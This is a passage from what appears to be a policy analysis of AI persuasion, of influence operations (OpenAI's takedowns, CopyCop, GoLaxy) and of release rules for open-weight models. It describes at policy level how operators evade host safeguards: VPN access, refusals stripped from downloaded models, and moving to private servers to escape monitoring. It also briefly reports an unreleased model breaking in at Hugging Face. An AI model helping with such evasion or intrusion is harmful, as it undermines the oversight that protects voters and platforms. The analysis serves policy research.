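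The experiment is a limited guide to elections. No one was voting on a basic income, and a chatbot would have many more chances to persuade users in the week before a vote, when they might ask it about the candidates. But the experiment is the best direct comparison so far between persuasion in a survey and persuasion in everyday use, and it found about a tenfold difference.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

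Text messages gave American campaigns a way to start conversations with voters. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Bots from Convos, one of the companies selling the service, introduce themselves, write a sentence and ask a question. Deseret News (2026) reports that the company's models draw on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, and that a voter can text the number again at any time before the election. A Democratic candidate in West Virginia decided to use such a system although he described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI".

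Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a Convos assistant to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 10,000 replied, only about 0.9 per cent. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7 per cent replied, and says that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

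Vector Political, another texting company, gave NPR higher figures. It said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts, which is an easier standard than staying for an hour. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. This is compatible with the stated response rate if each person received several texts, or if the company does not count a short reply as a conversation.

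The table shows this process for 100,000 voters. It assumes that 20 per cent of people change their view after a long exchange, about the rate that Zhongren Chen, Kalla and Le measured on immigration. It also assumes that 14 per cent of the change remains after several months, as in the contest with debaters and canvassers.

| | 1.7% reply, 10% of them stay | 1.7% reply, 20% of them stay | 10% reply, 20% of them stay |
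|---|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reply | 1,700 | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| Have a long exchange | 170 | 340 | 2,000 |
| Change their view | 34 | 68 | 400 |
| Still hold the new view months later | 5 | 10 | 56 |

The assumed rate of persuasion is generous. Zhongren Chen, Kalla and Le's participants discussed a policy, and a voter's choice of candidate may be harder to change. People who reply to a campaign's text may already support the candidate, or may want to tell the campaign to stop contacting them. The bots' messages are also short. But the table counts no persuasion from brief exchanges. If all 1,700 people who replied were as persuadable as those who stayed in the conversation, 340 would change their view.

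Far more people drop out at the first step than at any later one. If a better model raised the persuasion rate from 20 in 100 to 25, the middle column would gain 17 people, while doubling the reply rate from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent would add 68. The reply rate depends mainly on how voters feel about campaign texts. A woman in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five a day and found them "super, super annoying".

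### AI-generated adverts and the election result

Tadepalli estimates that at least $187 million went into adverts that campaigns made with AI for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of it, then lost badly. Tadepalli reports that the campaigns themselves acknowledged the adverts had not been very effective. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* says that research from the consultants' own trade association suggests synthetic adverts might backfire with voters.

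Tadepalli argues more broadly that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the side that used them most should have done better than its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a small one. If AI adverts had gained the Republicans half a point, polls that were wrong by four and a half points for unrelated reasons would have produced the same four-point error that Tadepalli describes. We also cannot know how the Republicans would have done with conventional adverts. By the same reasoning, the Wisconsin assistant would seem very successful because Taylor won by a wide margin, but a bot that exchanged texts with about 10,000 people had very little to do with that.

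The adverts are also a poor test of conversational persuasion. An AI-generated video saves a campaign the cost of actors and a film crew, but viewers see an advert much like any other and cannot argue with it, so its failure would be weak evidence about chatbots. A better test would randomly assign voters to AI or ordinary texting and survey both groups near election day. Campaigns could do this cheaply, since they already decide whom to text.

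### Whether attention is the limit

The sceptical explanation is that campaigns lack attention, not skill at arguing. Participants in experiments have agreed to listen and are paid for it, whereas a canvasser must first persuade someone to listen. Tadepalli adds that participants probably do not hold their views very strongly, that the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and that people trust it as a source by default. Simon accepts that AI systems can persuade people but thinks that turning this into meaningful influence may be harder. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention, somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's.

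Most of the evidence fits the part about attention. The Reddit bots succeeded among people who had asked for counterarguments, and the slanted assistant did much better when users had to discuss its subject. The part about weak opinions has less support. AI converted nearly half of the people who initially opposed a proposal, and Velez and colleagues found only uncertain signs that the open conversation worked less well on people with stronger views. Committed voters might therefore still change their minds if someone gets their attention.

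One reply to the sceptics is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) points out that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly scorned data and seemed far behind on advertising while relying heavily on digital adverts and Cambridge Analytica. The most important uses of AI in 2026 may likewise become known only later. The Reddit experiment supports this reply, since its accounts went unnoticed for months. The difficulty of detection also weakens one of Tadepalli's arguments, that the bots people meet online are obvious and unconvincing, because people would not notice the convincing ones.

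The 2016 case shows that a campaign can hide its methods, not that it can hide a large effect. Even if the campaign used Cambridge Analytica's profiles, they may not have changed many votes. Each election that passes without an unexplained swing makes a large hidden success less likely, although small ones could go unnoticed indefinitely. Similar fears about 2024 were not borne out. PolitiFact found that misinformation was common in that year's American election but relied largely on familiar techniques, such as false text posts and pictures taken out of context.

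A second reply is that a few hundred votes can decide a close race. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the 68 people in the middle column of the table could change it by up to 136. A campaign that texted 300,000 voters with the same success could overturn a lead of 400. Some races are that close, and texting in the last week avoids most of the decay in the effect. This gives a campaign a sound reason to buy the service, but it is a weaker reason to fear that AI will decide elections, because the opponent can buy it too, and because phone calls, adverts and human volunteers can also move a few hundred votes. The risk is greater where only one side uses the technology or where it works by deception, since the other side then has no chance to answer.

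The most serious reply is that people now seek out chatbots themselves. Hundreds of millions use them each week, and some ask about politics without a campaign texting them first. Such a user has chosen the subject, is willing to read a long answer and may regard the source as neutral. These conditions are close to those in which AI persuades best in experiments. Velez and colleagues' result is only partly reassuring, because their chatbot raised a subject that few users cared about, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Their estimate of a 1 per cent shift is uncertain, but a shift of that size would amount to a great many people if a popular assistant slanted its answers for all its users.

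That kind of influence belongs mainly to whoever runs the assistant. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to favour a candidate would still have to attract users to their own app, or get an existing service to adopt the altered model without noticing the change. Campaigns can more easily influence what chatbots tell voters by writing the pages that the chatbots read. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots answering questions about Georgia's Senate race kept citing the campaign site of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its pages on the issues were detailed and clearly labelled.

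## What control is lost when a model's weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what people do with private copies, or cut those people off. The fourth premise is that this loss matters, and the influence operations exposed so far support it only in part. OpenAI has found several operations on its own service, but mostly after they had started posting, and at least one went ahead with other tools when ChatGPT refused to help. Its monitoring has been more useful for identifying who was behind an operation and what they intended than for preventing it. An operator who runs a model privately leaves no such evidence with a host.

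### What a host can do

| Control | With a hosted model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | The host can forbid covert political campaigns and enforce the rule | A licence can forbid them, but the publisher cannot see who breaks it |
| Refusals | The host can train the model to decline some requests and add filters around it | The trained refusals come with the file; the host's filters do not |
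| Monitoring | The host can look for patterns across many requests | Nobody can do this on a private machine |
| Bans | The host can close accounts and block addresses | The publisher can restrict who downloads the file, but not what they do with it afterwards |
| Logs | Investigators can match requests with messages that appear online | Any logs are on the operator's own machines |
| Withdrawal | The host can change or retire the model for everyone | Existing copies keep working |

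The refusals are less durable than the table suggests, because people with the necessary skills can remove them from a downloaded model.

Monitoring is probably the most important control lost, because a single request for political text rarely looks suspicious. A student, a campaign volunteer and a covert operator might all ask for a short comment blaming data centres for high electricity bills. When a model answers each request separately, no single request justifies a refusal, but a host can notice when one account asks for two hundred such comments, each in the voice of a different American.

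Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, points out that hosts do not have to monitor their users. Some may do little monitoring. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor and ban those customers, as any other host can. But a customer who wants to avoid this can move the same model to a private machine, which is impossible if the weights are secret.

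### Operations that OpenAI found on its own service

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments from fake accounts and sending complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

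The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the user's later requests gave OpenAI an unusually detailed description of a much larger effort. The user's reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. According to the reports, the teams had also tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it matched other details to real posts, including a rare hashtag attacking Takaichi.

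Few people seem to have seen those posts. No video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views by late November. The user reported that social networks removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. According to another report, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts got more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign may have had a worse effect on individual targets, since the user described Chinese dissidents who posted less, or gave up, after sustained harassment.

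OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to rate how far an operation spreads. The scale runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means the activity stayed on one platform, category 3 means it reached several communities on several platforms, and category 4 means it reached mainstream media. The February 2026 report rated three other operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) cover later cases.

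| Operation | Likely origin | What ChatGPT helped write | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone" | Several countries, including Pakistan and Armenia | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" | Russia | Articles and posts on African politics | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
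| "Fish Food" | Russia | Posts for the pro-Russian Rybar network and for seemingly unrelated accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| Data centres and tariffs | China | Comments and cartoons about American technology policy | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |

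The scale measures spread, so even a high category would not show that anyone changed their mind. The "Fish Food" case also suggests that the text itself contributed little to the spread. The operator generated seven posts with one prompt, and six accounts on X published one each. The post with over 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827 followers. The posts differed in wording and were not randomly assigned to accounts, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

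The operators' requests to ChatGPT revealed things that their posts did not. The "No Bell" user told ChatGPT that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The main "Fish Food" user asked it to edit sales proposals for covert political work in Africa, with budgets of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute started with a few AI-written posts and led to a website that claimed a long list of eminent experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles there and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, rather than written by ChatGPT. An outsider could have spotted the copying, but would have found it much harder to link the institute to the people in Russia who had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

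OpenAI's controls were much less effective at keeping people out. The company does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, but operators in both countries reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Some operations also resumed after they were exposed. OpenAI first reported "Stop News" in October 2024, and it was active again the following year, although its main X account had only 172 followers (OpenAI, 2025). Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that operators typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the work. In those cases, a host can see and stop only part of an operation.

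These cases cannot show how many operations OpenAI missed. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it competes with the Chinese companies whose open-weight models appear in some of its reports. But most of the posts and websites it describes are public, so others can check much of the evidence.

### CopyCop's move to its own servers

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, appears to have switched from a hosted model to open-weight ones. The security company Recorded Future first described the network in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). CopyCop then had twelve sites, with names such as the Boston Times and the Miami Chronicle, and had published more than 19,000 articles. It took stories from real news outlets and used a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. The operators sometimes forgot to delete their instructions,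 and more than 90 articles on one site still included a request to rewrite the story from a conservative position, against the French government's "liberal policies". Recorded Future concluded from such traces that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models.

The network registered 120 more websites in three days in May 2024 (Recorded Future, 2024). By September 2025 it had set up over 300 that year, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025). These included at least 200 that Recorded Future had not previously counted and 94 aimed at Germany's election. Recorded Future thinks that John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2024 Dougan acknowledged owning some of the early sites but denied that they were part of a Russian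 influence operation.

Evidence suggests that the network now runs its own models. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. Footage from an interview with French media showed a script of his that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. A website linked to him had a login page for a similar program. The US Treasury and the *Washington Post* have reported that the GRU helped pay for his servers.

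This is good evidence that Dougan ran models privately, but weaker evidence about which model wrote the articles. Recorded Future names two altered versions of Llama 3, each with 8 billion parameters, as likely candidates, partly because they were popular and fitted Dougan's description. One article also included a leftover sentence in which the model gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. This is a weak clue, because Recorded Future gives Llama's cutoff as March 2023 and models often get this date wrong. It is also unclear what share of the articles the private models wrote.

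Self-hosting gave the operators privacy and protection from bans. It also let them train a model on Russian state media, which a Western host might have noticed. But it probably did not cause the network's growth, because the burst of new sites in May 2024 came only weeks after Recorded Future found traces of OpenAI's models. Self-hosting may also have made the articles worse. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions, and it found articles with formatting errors made by the model. Carelessness must explain some of the mistakes, though, since the operators were already leaving prompts in their articles in 2024.

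The AI-written articles were mostly filler that made the sites look like working newspapers, and they attracted almost no attention on social media in the spring of 2024. The stories that spread were human fabrications, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought Highgrove House, a former home of King Charles. One post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories regularly reach categories 3 and 4 of the Breakout Scale and have reached 5, so they have spread further than those of most operations that OpenAI banned. Much of this spread came from pro-Russian influencers and other Russian networks sharing the stories.

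CopyCop is therefore a strong example of an operation that no model host can cut off, but a poor example of targeted persuasion, because it tailors its articles to broad audiences, such as French conservatives, and does not collect data on individual readers or talk to them. Self-hosting the model did not hide CopyCop's websites. Recorded Future found them through shared servers, domain names registered in batches and reused email addresses, none of which depend on who runs the model.

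### GoLaxy: personal profiles and an openly available model

Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe something much closer to targeted persuasion. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found the documents, and the *New York Times* reported on them in August 2025. They total 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Vanderbilt has since published them, according to Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

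GoLaxy's main product is the Smart Propaganda System, or "GoPro". According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), GoLaxy collects people's social media data, builds profiles from it, and uses them to engage people through AI personas that adapt to their replies. Benson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the personas are bots with invented profiles that look and interact like real people. SC Media reports that, according to Goldstein, the company uses DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. If the system works as described, it combines personal data, conversation and an open-weight model in one covert operation.

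Much of this description comes from GoLaxy itself, which has an obvious reason to exaggerate what its system can do if it hopes to sell it to officials. In the documents, the company claims that it can reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government, according to the *New York Times* article archived in the AI Incident Database. Benson and Goldstein write only that the firm "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

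There is firmer evidence that GoLaxy collected data on individuals. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the two researchers say it had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The Record describes the 117 as Republicans, a detail the essay does not include. GoLaxy denies collecting data targeting US officials. Even if the profiles are real, they don't show that GoLaxy sent messages to the people profiled, and the researchers found its active operations appeared limited to the Indo-Pacific. Defense One (2025) reports their finding that GoLaxy ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. Those campaigns are evidence that the company did more than make sales pitches, but nobody has shown that its personas changed anyone's opinion or that the profiles made the personas more persuasive.

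The case also provides little evidence about the effect of publishing weights, because publication removes a useful control only if the model's host would otherwise have used it. DeepSeek offers its models through a hosted service as well as for download. A research institute under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, so the company could probably have got access to a Chinese model even if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret. A Chinese host would also have had little reason to report the operation to investigators in Taiwan or the United States.

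GoLaxy also has competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a large industry of Chinese firms that monitor and manage public opinion, mostly within China, and warns against exaggerating or underestimating their impact. Many of these firms have state clients, so the same doubt about release applies to them.

### How much monitoring can cost an operator

Musser's Georgetown University study sets out the economic argument that open-weight models weaken the controls on hosted ones. A propagandist can pay people to write posts, or have a model draft them and pay people to review the drafts. With a hosted model, a draft may also get the propagandist banned, and someone then has to spend time setting up a new account.

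Let *c* be the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, *d* the chance that a draft leads to a ban, and *b* the cost of getting around each ban. A share *h* of the hosted model's drafts is usable, compared with a share *o* of the open-weight model's. A usable post then costs (*c* + *b* × *d*) / *h* with the hosted model and *c* / *o* with the open one. The hosted model is cheaper as long as

*b × d < c × (h − o) / o*.

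The left side is the expected monitoring cost per draft. The right side is what the better model saves by producing fewer unusable drafts. The operator should switch once monitoring costs more than this saving.

Suppose that workers earn $6 an hour and can either write 15 posts an hour or review 90 drafts. Reviewing a draft then costs 6.7 cents, and computing adds 1 cent. If 80 per cent of the hosted model's drafts are usable and 72 per cent of the open-weight model's are, the open-weight model produces 90 per cent as many usable drafts from the same number of attempts.

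| Way of producing 10 million posts | Cost |
|---|---|
| People write every post | $4.00 million |
| Open-weight model, with people reviewing drafts | $1.06 million |
| Hosted model without monitoring, with people reviewing drafts | $0.96 million |

If no open-weight model existed, monitoring could add about $3 million to the operator's costs before the operator went back to human writers, but it can add only about $106,000 when the operator can switch to an open model. If each ban costs $7.50 of a worker's time, the open model becomes cheaper once bans come more often than about once in 880 drafts. Without it, bans would have to come every 31 drafts to make human writers cheaper.

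Musser's own estimates cover a wide range of wages, working speeds and computing prices. The maximum is similarly under $250,000 for 10 million posts when both models produce usable text more than half the time and the open model is 90 per cent as good as the hosted one. Without an open alternative, the maximum ranges from under $1 million to about $3.5 million, depending on the hosted model's quality.

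An operator also has to set up an open-weight model, which helps explain why small operations still use ChatGPT. Musser assumes that adapting an open model costs $600 and makes it as good as a hosted model whose provider detects one draft in a thousand. The open model then becomes cheaper after about 130,000 posts, with a range of 38,000 to 420,000. Musser also suggests that propagandists may stay with an easy tool even when another would save them money.

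These figures are rough because the wages come from a few reports about Russian operations and the computing prices date from 2023. The cost of a ban includes only the time needed to regain access, although a ban can also expose an entire operation. Including exposure would raise the left side of the inequality and make an operator switch sooner, but it would not raise the maximum, which depends only on how much worse the open model is. A host that monitors more strictly may therefore drive away careful operators and catch mainly those who underestimate the risk.

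Automation lowers the maximum further. If the operator in the example discarded unusable drafts automatically instead of paying people to review them, each draft would cost 1 cent, and monitoring could add only about $14,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Such an operator has very little financial reason to accept a host's monitoring.

Musser's model counts every usable post as equally good, so it understates what a sender who pays for an audience loses by switching to a less persuasive model. In the earlier example of chatbots that recruit voters through adverts, switching to a free but slightly less persuasive model raised the cost of each persuaded voter by about $7. Monitoring could therefore add up to that amount per persuaded voter before switching became cheaper. The amount shrinks as open-weight models catch up in persuasiveness.

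### What release adds to existing tools

Suppose that covert campaigns using hosted models, older open-weight models and human writers would mislead 1,000 people, and that releasing a new model's weights would raise the number to 1,100. The marginal risk, meaning the harm added by the release, is then 100 more people misled, even if the new model wrote every message that the 1,100 received. Most objections to the fourth premise are arguments that this difference is small.

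Hosted models already write political persuasion on request, and did so in almost every conversation in the benchmark of seven leading models. A campaign that argues openly for its candidate therefore gains little from a downloadable model. The difference is larger for work that hosted models refuse to do. The Chinese operators who got ChatGPT to write comments about electricity prices could not get it to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a well-known dissident. A private model without refusals would write both. Publishing weights therefore helps manipulation, such as harassment and deception, more than it helps persuasion in general.

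Covert operators did keep using hosted models despite the monitoring. OpenAI notes the irony that two Chinese operations used American AI to criticise American AI, and says it does not know why they chose it. The monitoring did not deter them, but it did get them caught. The number of operations caught using hosted models is a poor guide to what most operators use, because investigators are far more likely to find an operation when a host monitors the model's use. CopyCop's private models became known largely because Dougan talked about them in public and the network published its mistakes.

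Operators gain most from release if hosts would refuse or expose them and they have no friendly host to turn to. A small firm that runs fake accounts for clients could be in this position, and so could a domestic campaign that wants to hide its role. A state-backed company with access to its own country's models gains less.

Another objection is that human propaganda was already cheap. Musser's estimates of the cost of a human-written post average 44 cents, so a government could buy a million for $440,000. By the end of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Twitter had released data on about 17 million posts from covert accounts linked to Serbia and a similar number from accounts linked to Saudi Arabia. Musser estimates that language models can still cut the cost of writing by up to 70 per cent, and they also let operators work in languages they don't speak. CopyCop, for example, has added sites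 in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. But hosted models offer nearly all of these benefits too. The low cost of human writers is therefore a reason to worry less about AI propaganda in general, and the risk from the remaining savings comes mostly from AI itself, not from published weights.

The strongest objection to withholding a new model's weights is that persuasive models, such as the large version of Llama, are already public and cannot be recalled. Withholding the new model would also achieve little if another developer published a similar one the next month. But if the new model were much more persuasive than those already available, withholding it could still prevent that improvement from spreading.

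Comparing each release only with its predecessor can also be misleading. If each year's best open-weight model moved opinion by one point more than the last, every release would look nearly harmless, but after five years anyone could run a model five points more persuasive than today's. An assessment that also used a fixed baseline would show the total change, but not which developer could have prevented it.

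Open weights also help researchers and people who defend against manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues could train and compare models of very different sizes because the weights were public, and Olejnik could test how well small models stay in character without asking a host for permission. Recorded Future could compare CopyCop's articles with what was known about public models. But studying a copy of a model does not reveal who else is using it, so it cannot replace a host's logs. A developer could also give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them, but it might pass over those who want to show that the model is dangerously persuasive.

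## Rules for developers and for the release of models

No rule for developers can recall Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that researchers made about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Release rules can affect later models, and could make altered copies of existing ones a little harder to find. But companies and governments wrote most of these rules to address hacking and biological weapons, so even a new model built to persuade could often be released without anyone measuring how persuasive it is.

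### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

Leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's list included persuasion until April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it from the "tracked categories", which now cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

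OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria. That conclusion is reasonable on severity, since a campaign could swing a referendum by deceit without coming near either figure. But persuasion is easier to measure than most of the risks that stayed on the list, because researchers can test it directly on consenting adults, which they cannot do with a biological attack.

OpenAI now relies on its rules against manipulating political views, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It can apply these only to models it hosts. Under the framework, publishing a model's weights may require a new assessment, and testers should consider retraining a model whose weights will be released. But this applies only to the tracked categories, so the framework does not require anyone to measure how persuasive a model is, or could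 become, before OpenAI publishes it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training (Fortune, 2025). This matters because further training can increase a model's persuasiveness more than a large increase in size does.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the hacking abilities of OpenAI's coming Astra model and to an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra.

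Persuasion has meanwhile returned in another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories of risk and includes influence operations and election interference in the definition. It describes three levels of ability, with examples, for each of the other categories, but gives none for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to monitor how the model is used.

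Google added manipulation to its framework a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory. It is unclear whether a model that shifted people's views on a tax question by ten points would reach it.

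Google could still publish a model even if it reached the threshold. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the weights, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It may accept weaker protection if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, or if similar models with weaker security are already public. The last condition makes the standard easier to meet each time another developer publishes a more persuasive model.

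### Testing before release

Testing a model for persuasion costs little by the standards of AI development. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model beats the most persuasive open-weight model already available. It randomly assigns people to talk to one or the other. If people's final opinions have a standard deviation of *s* points after adjusting for where they started, and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points, each group needs roughly

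*n = 16 × s² / d²*

people. With *s* at 20 and *d* at 3, that is about 710 in each group, or 1,400 in all. If each spends 20 minutes at £9 an hour, they cost about £4,300. Detecting a difference of one point would take 12,800 people and about £38,000.

Deciding which version of a model to test is harder. A reward model made Llama 3.1 8B about 50% more persuasive, so a test of the plain model would have missed about a third of the persuasiveness a determined user could get from it. A useful test would include a serious attempt to make the model more persuasive. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how effectively a model manipulates people and how often it tries to. Effectiveness matters more for an open-weight model, because a user can use new instructions or training to change how often it tries.

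A test also needs a threshold for withholding a model, and neither OpenAI nor Google has said how many points of persuasive effect would meet it. Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models would at least show how much risk it adds. A gain of half a point would be a poor reason to withhold a model with many other uses, but a gain of ten points would be worth a delay.

That delay could be a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model to a few testers or through a hosted service and publishes the weights later. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, partly because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news. A period of hosting lets a developer see how people misuse a model while it can still ban them, but it only delays private use.

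American law doesn't require either step for persuasion. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). American open-weight models are reportedly exempt even from this review (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026), but MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a developer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks should not depend on its business decision to publish the weights. That seems right, but even if open-weight models were included, a reviewer who looked only for help with hacking or weapons would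 miss persuasion.

### Licences, built-in safeguards and download sites

A developer can attach conditions to a model when it publishes the weights. Meta's terms for Llama forbid using it to create or promote disinformation, or to pass off its output as written by a human. Such terms are hard to enforce abroad. John Mark Dougan, who is linked to CopyCop, has spoken publicly about an "uncensored" Llama, and a lawsuit in California would do little to deter him in Moscow.

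Licence terms could have more effect on a consultancy with clients, assets and a reputation to lose, but it could choose a model with fewer conditions. EconoTimes reports that Alibaba published its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Neither licence restricts what people use the model for. A licence that banned political manipulation would also conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which allows no limits on use.

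Safeguards inside the model would not depend on users' honesty, but users can often remove ordinary refusals easily (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*; Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Researchers have tried two main ways of making safeguards last. One is to train the model against simulated attempts to retrain it, so that its refusals are harder to undo, but later testers broke some of these defences with small changes to the attack. The other is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text so that the model doesn't learn it. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this in 2025 with material on biological weapons, and their models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on that material.

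That result is encouraging for biology but would be hard to repeat for persuasion. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant. Persuasion depends on writing clearly, knowing relevant facts and answering objections, and a model without those abilities would be useless for most other work. The developer could instead try to make the model's refusals of deceptive requests hard to remove, but a user could ask for an ordinary one-sided argument and then post it under a false identity.

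A safeguard against retraining would also not stop someone from using a reward model to choose among drafts, because this does not require retraining the model that writes them.

Most people get open-weight models from a few sites, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. A government could require these sites to identify uploaders, remove models advertised for deception, or keep records of downloads. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should look to the firms that provide access to models, which are often well placed to act. Removing models altered so that they no longer refuse requests might have inconvenienced CopyCop, since Recorded Future thinks it probably used two of them. But people can also share models without a website. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about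 4 if compressed to half a byte, so it fits on a memory stick. These requirements would also be hard to apply to persuasion, because a model trained to write fundraising letters might look much like one trained to deceive.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Nobody may sell, provide or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

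These bans also cover open-source systems and anyone who builds a manipulative chatbot from a downloaded model. But they were not written for ordinary political argument, and it is unclear how they would apply to a lie that changed someone's vote. The deception affected the voter's decision, but a prosecutor would still have to show significant harm. Authorities would also have to find the operator, who might be abroad. The bans therefore make some uses of a small persuasive model illegal without making them harder to carry out.

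The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These developers must document how they made the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information is exempt from the first two duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

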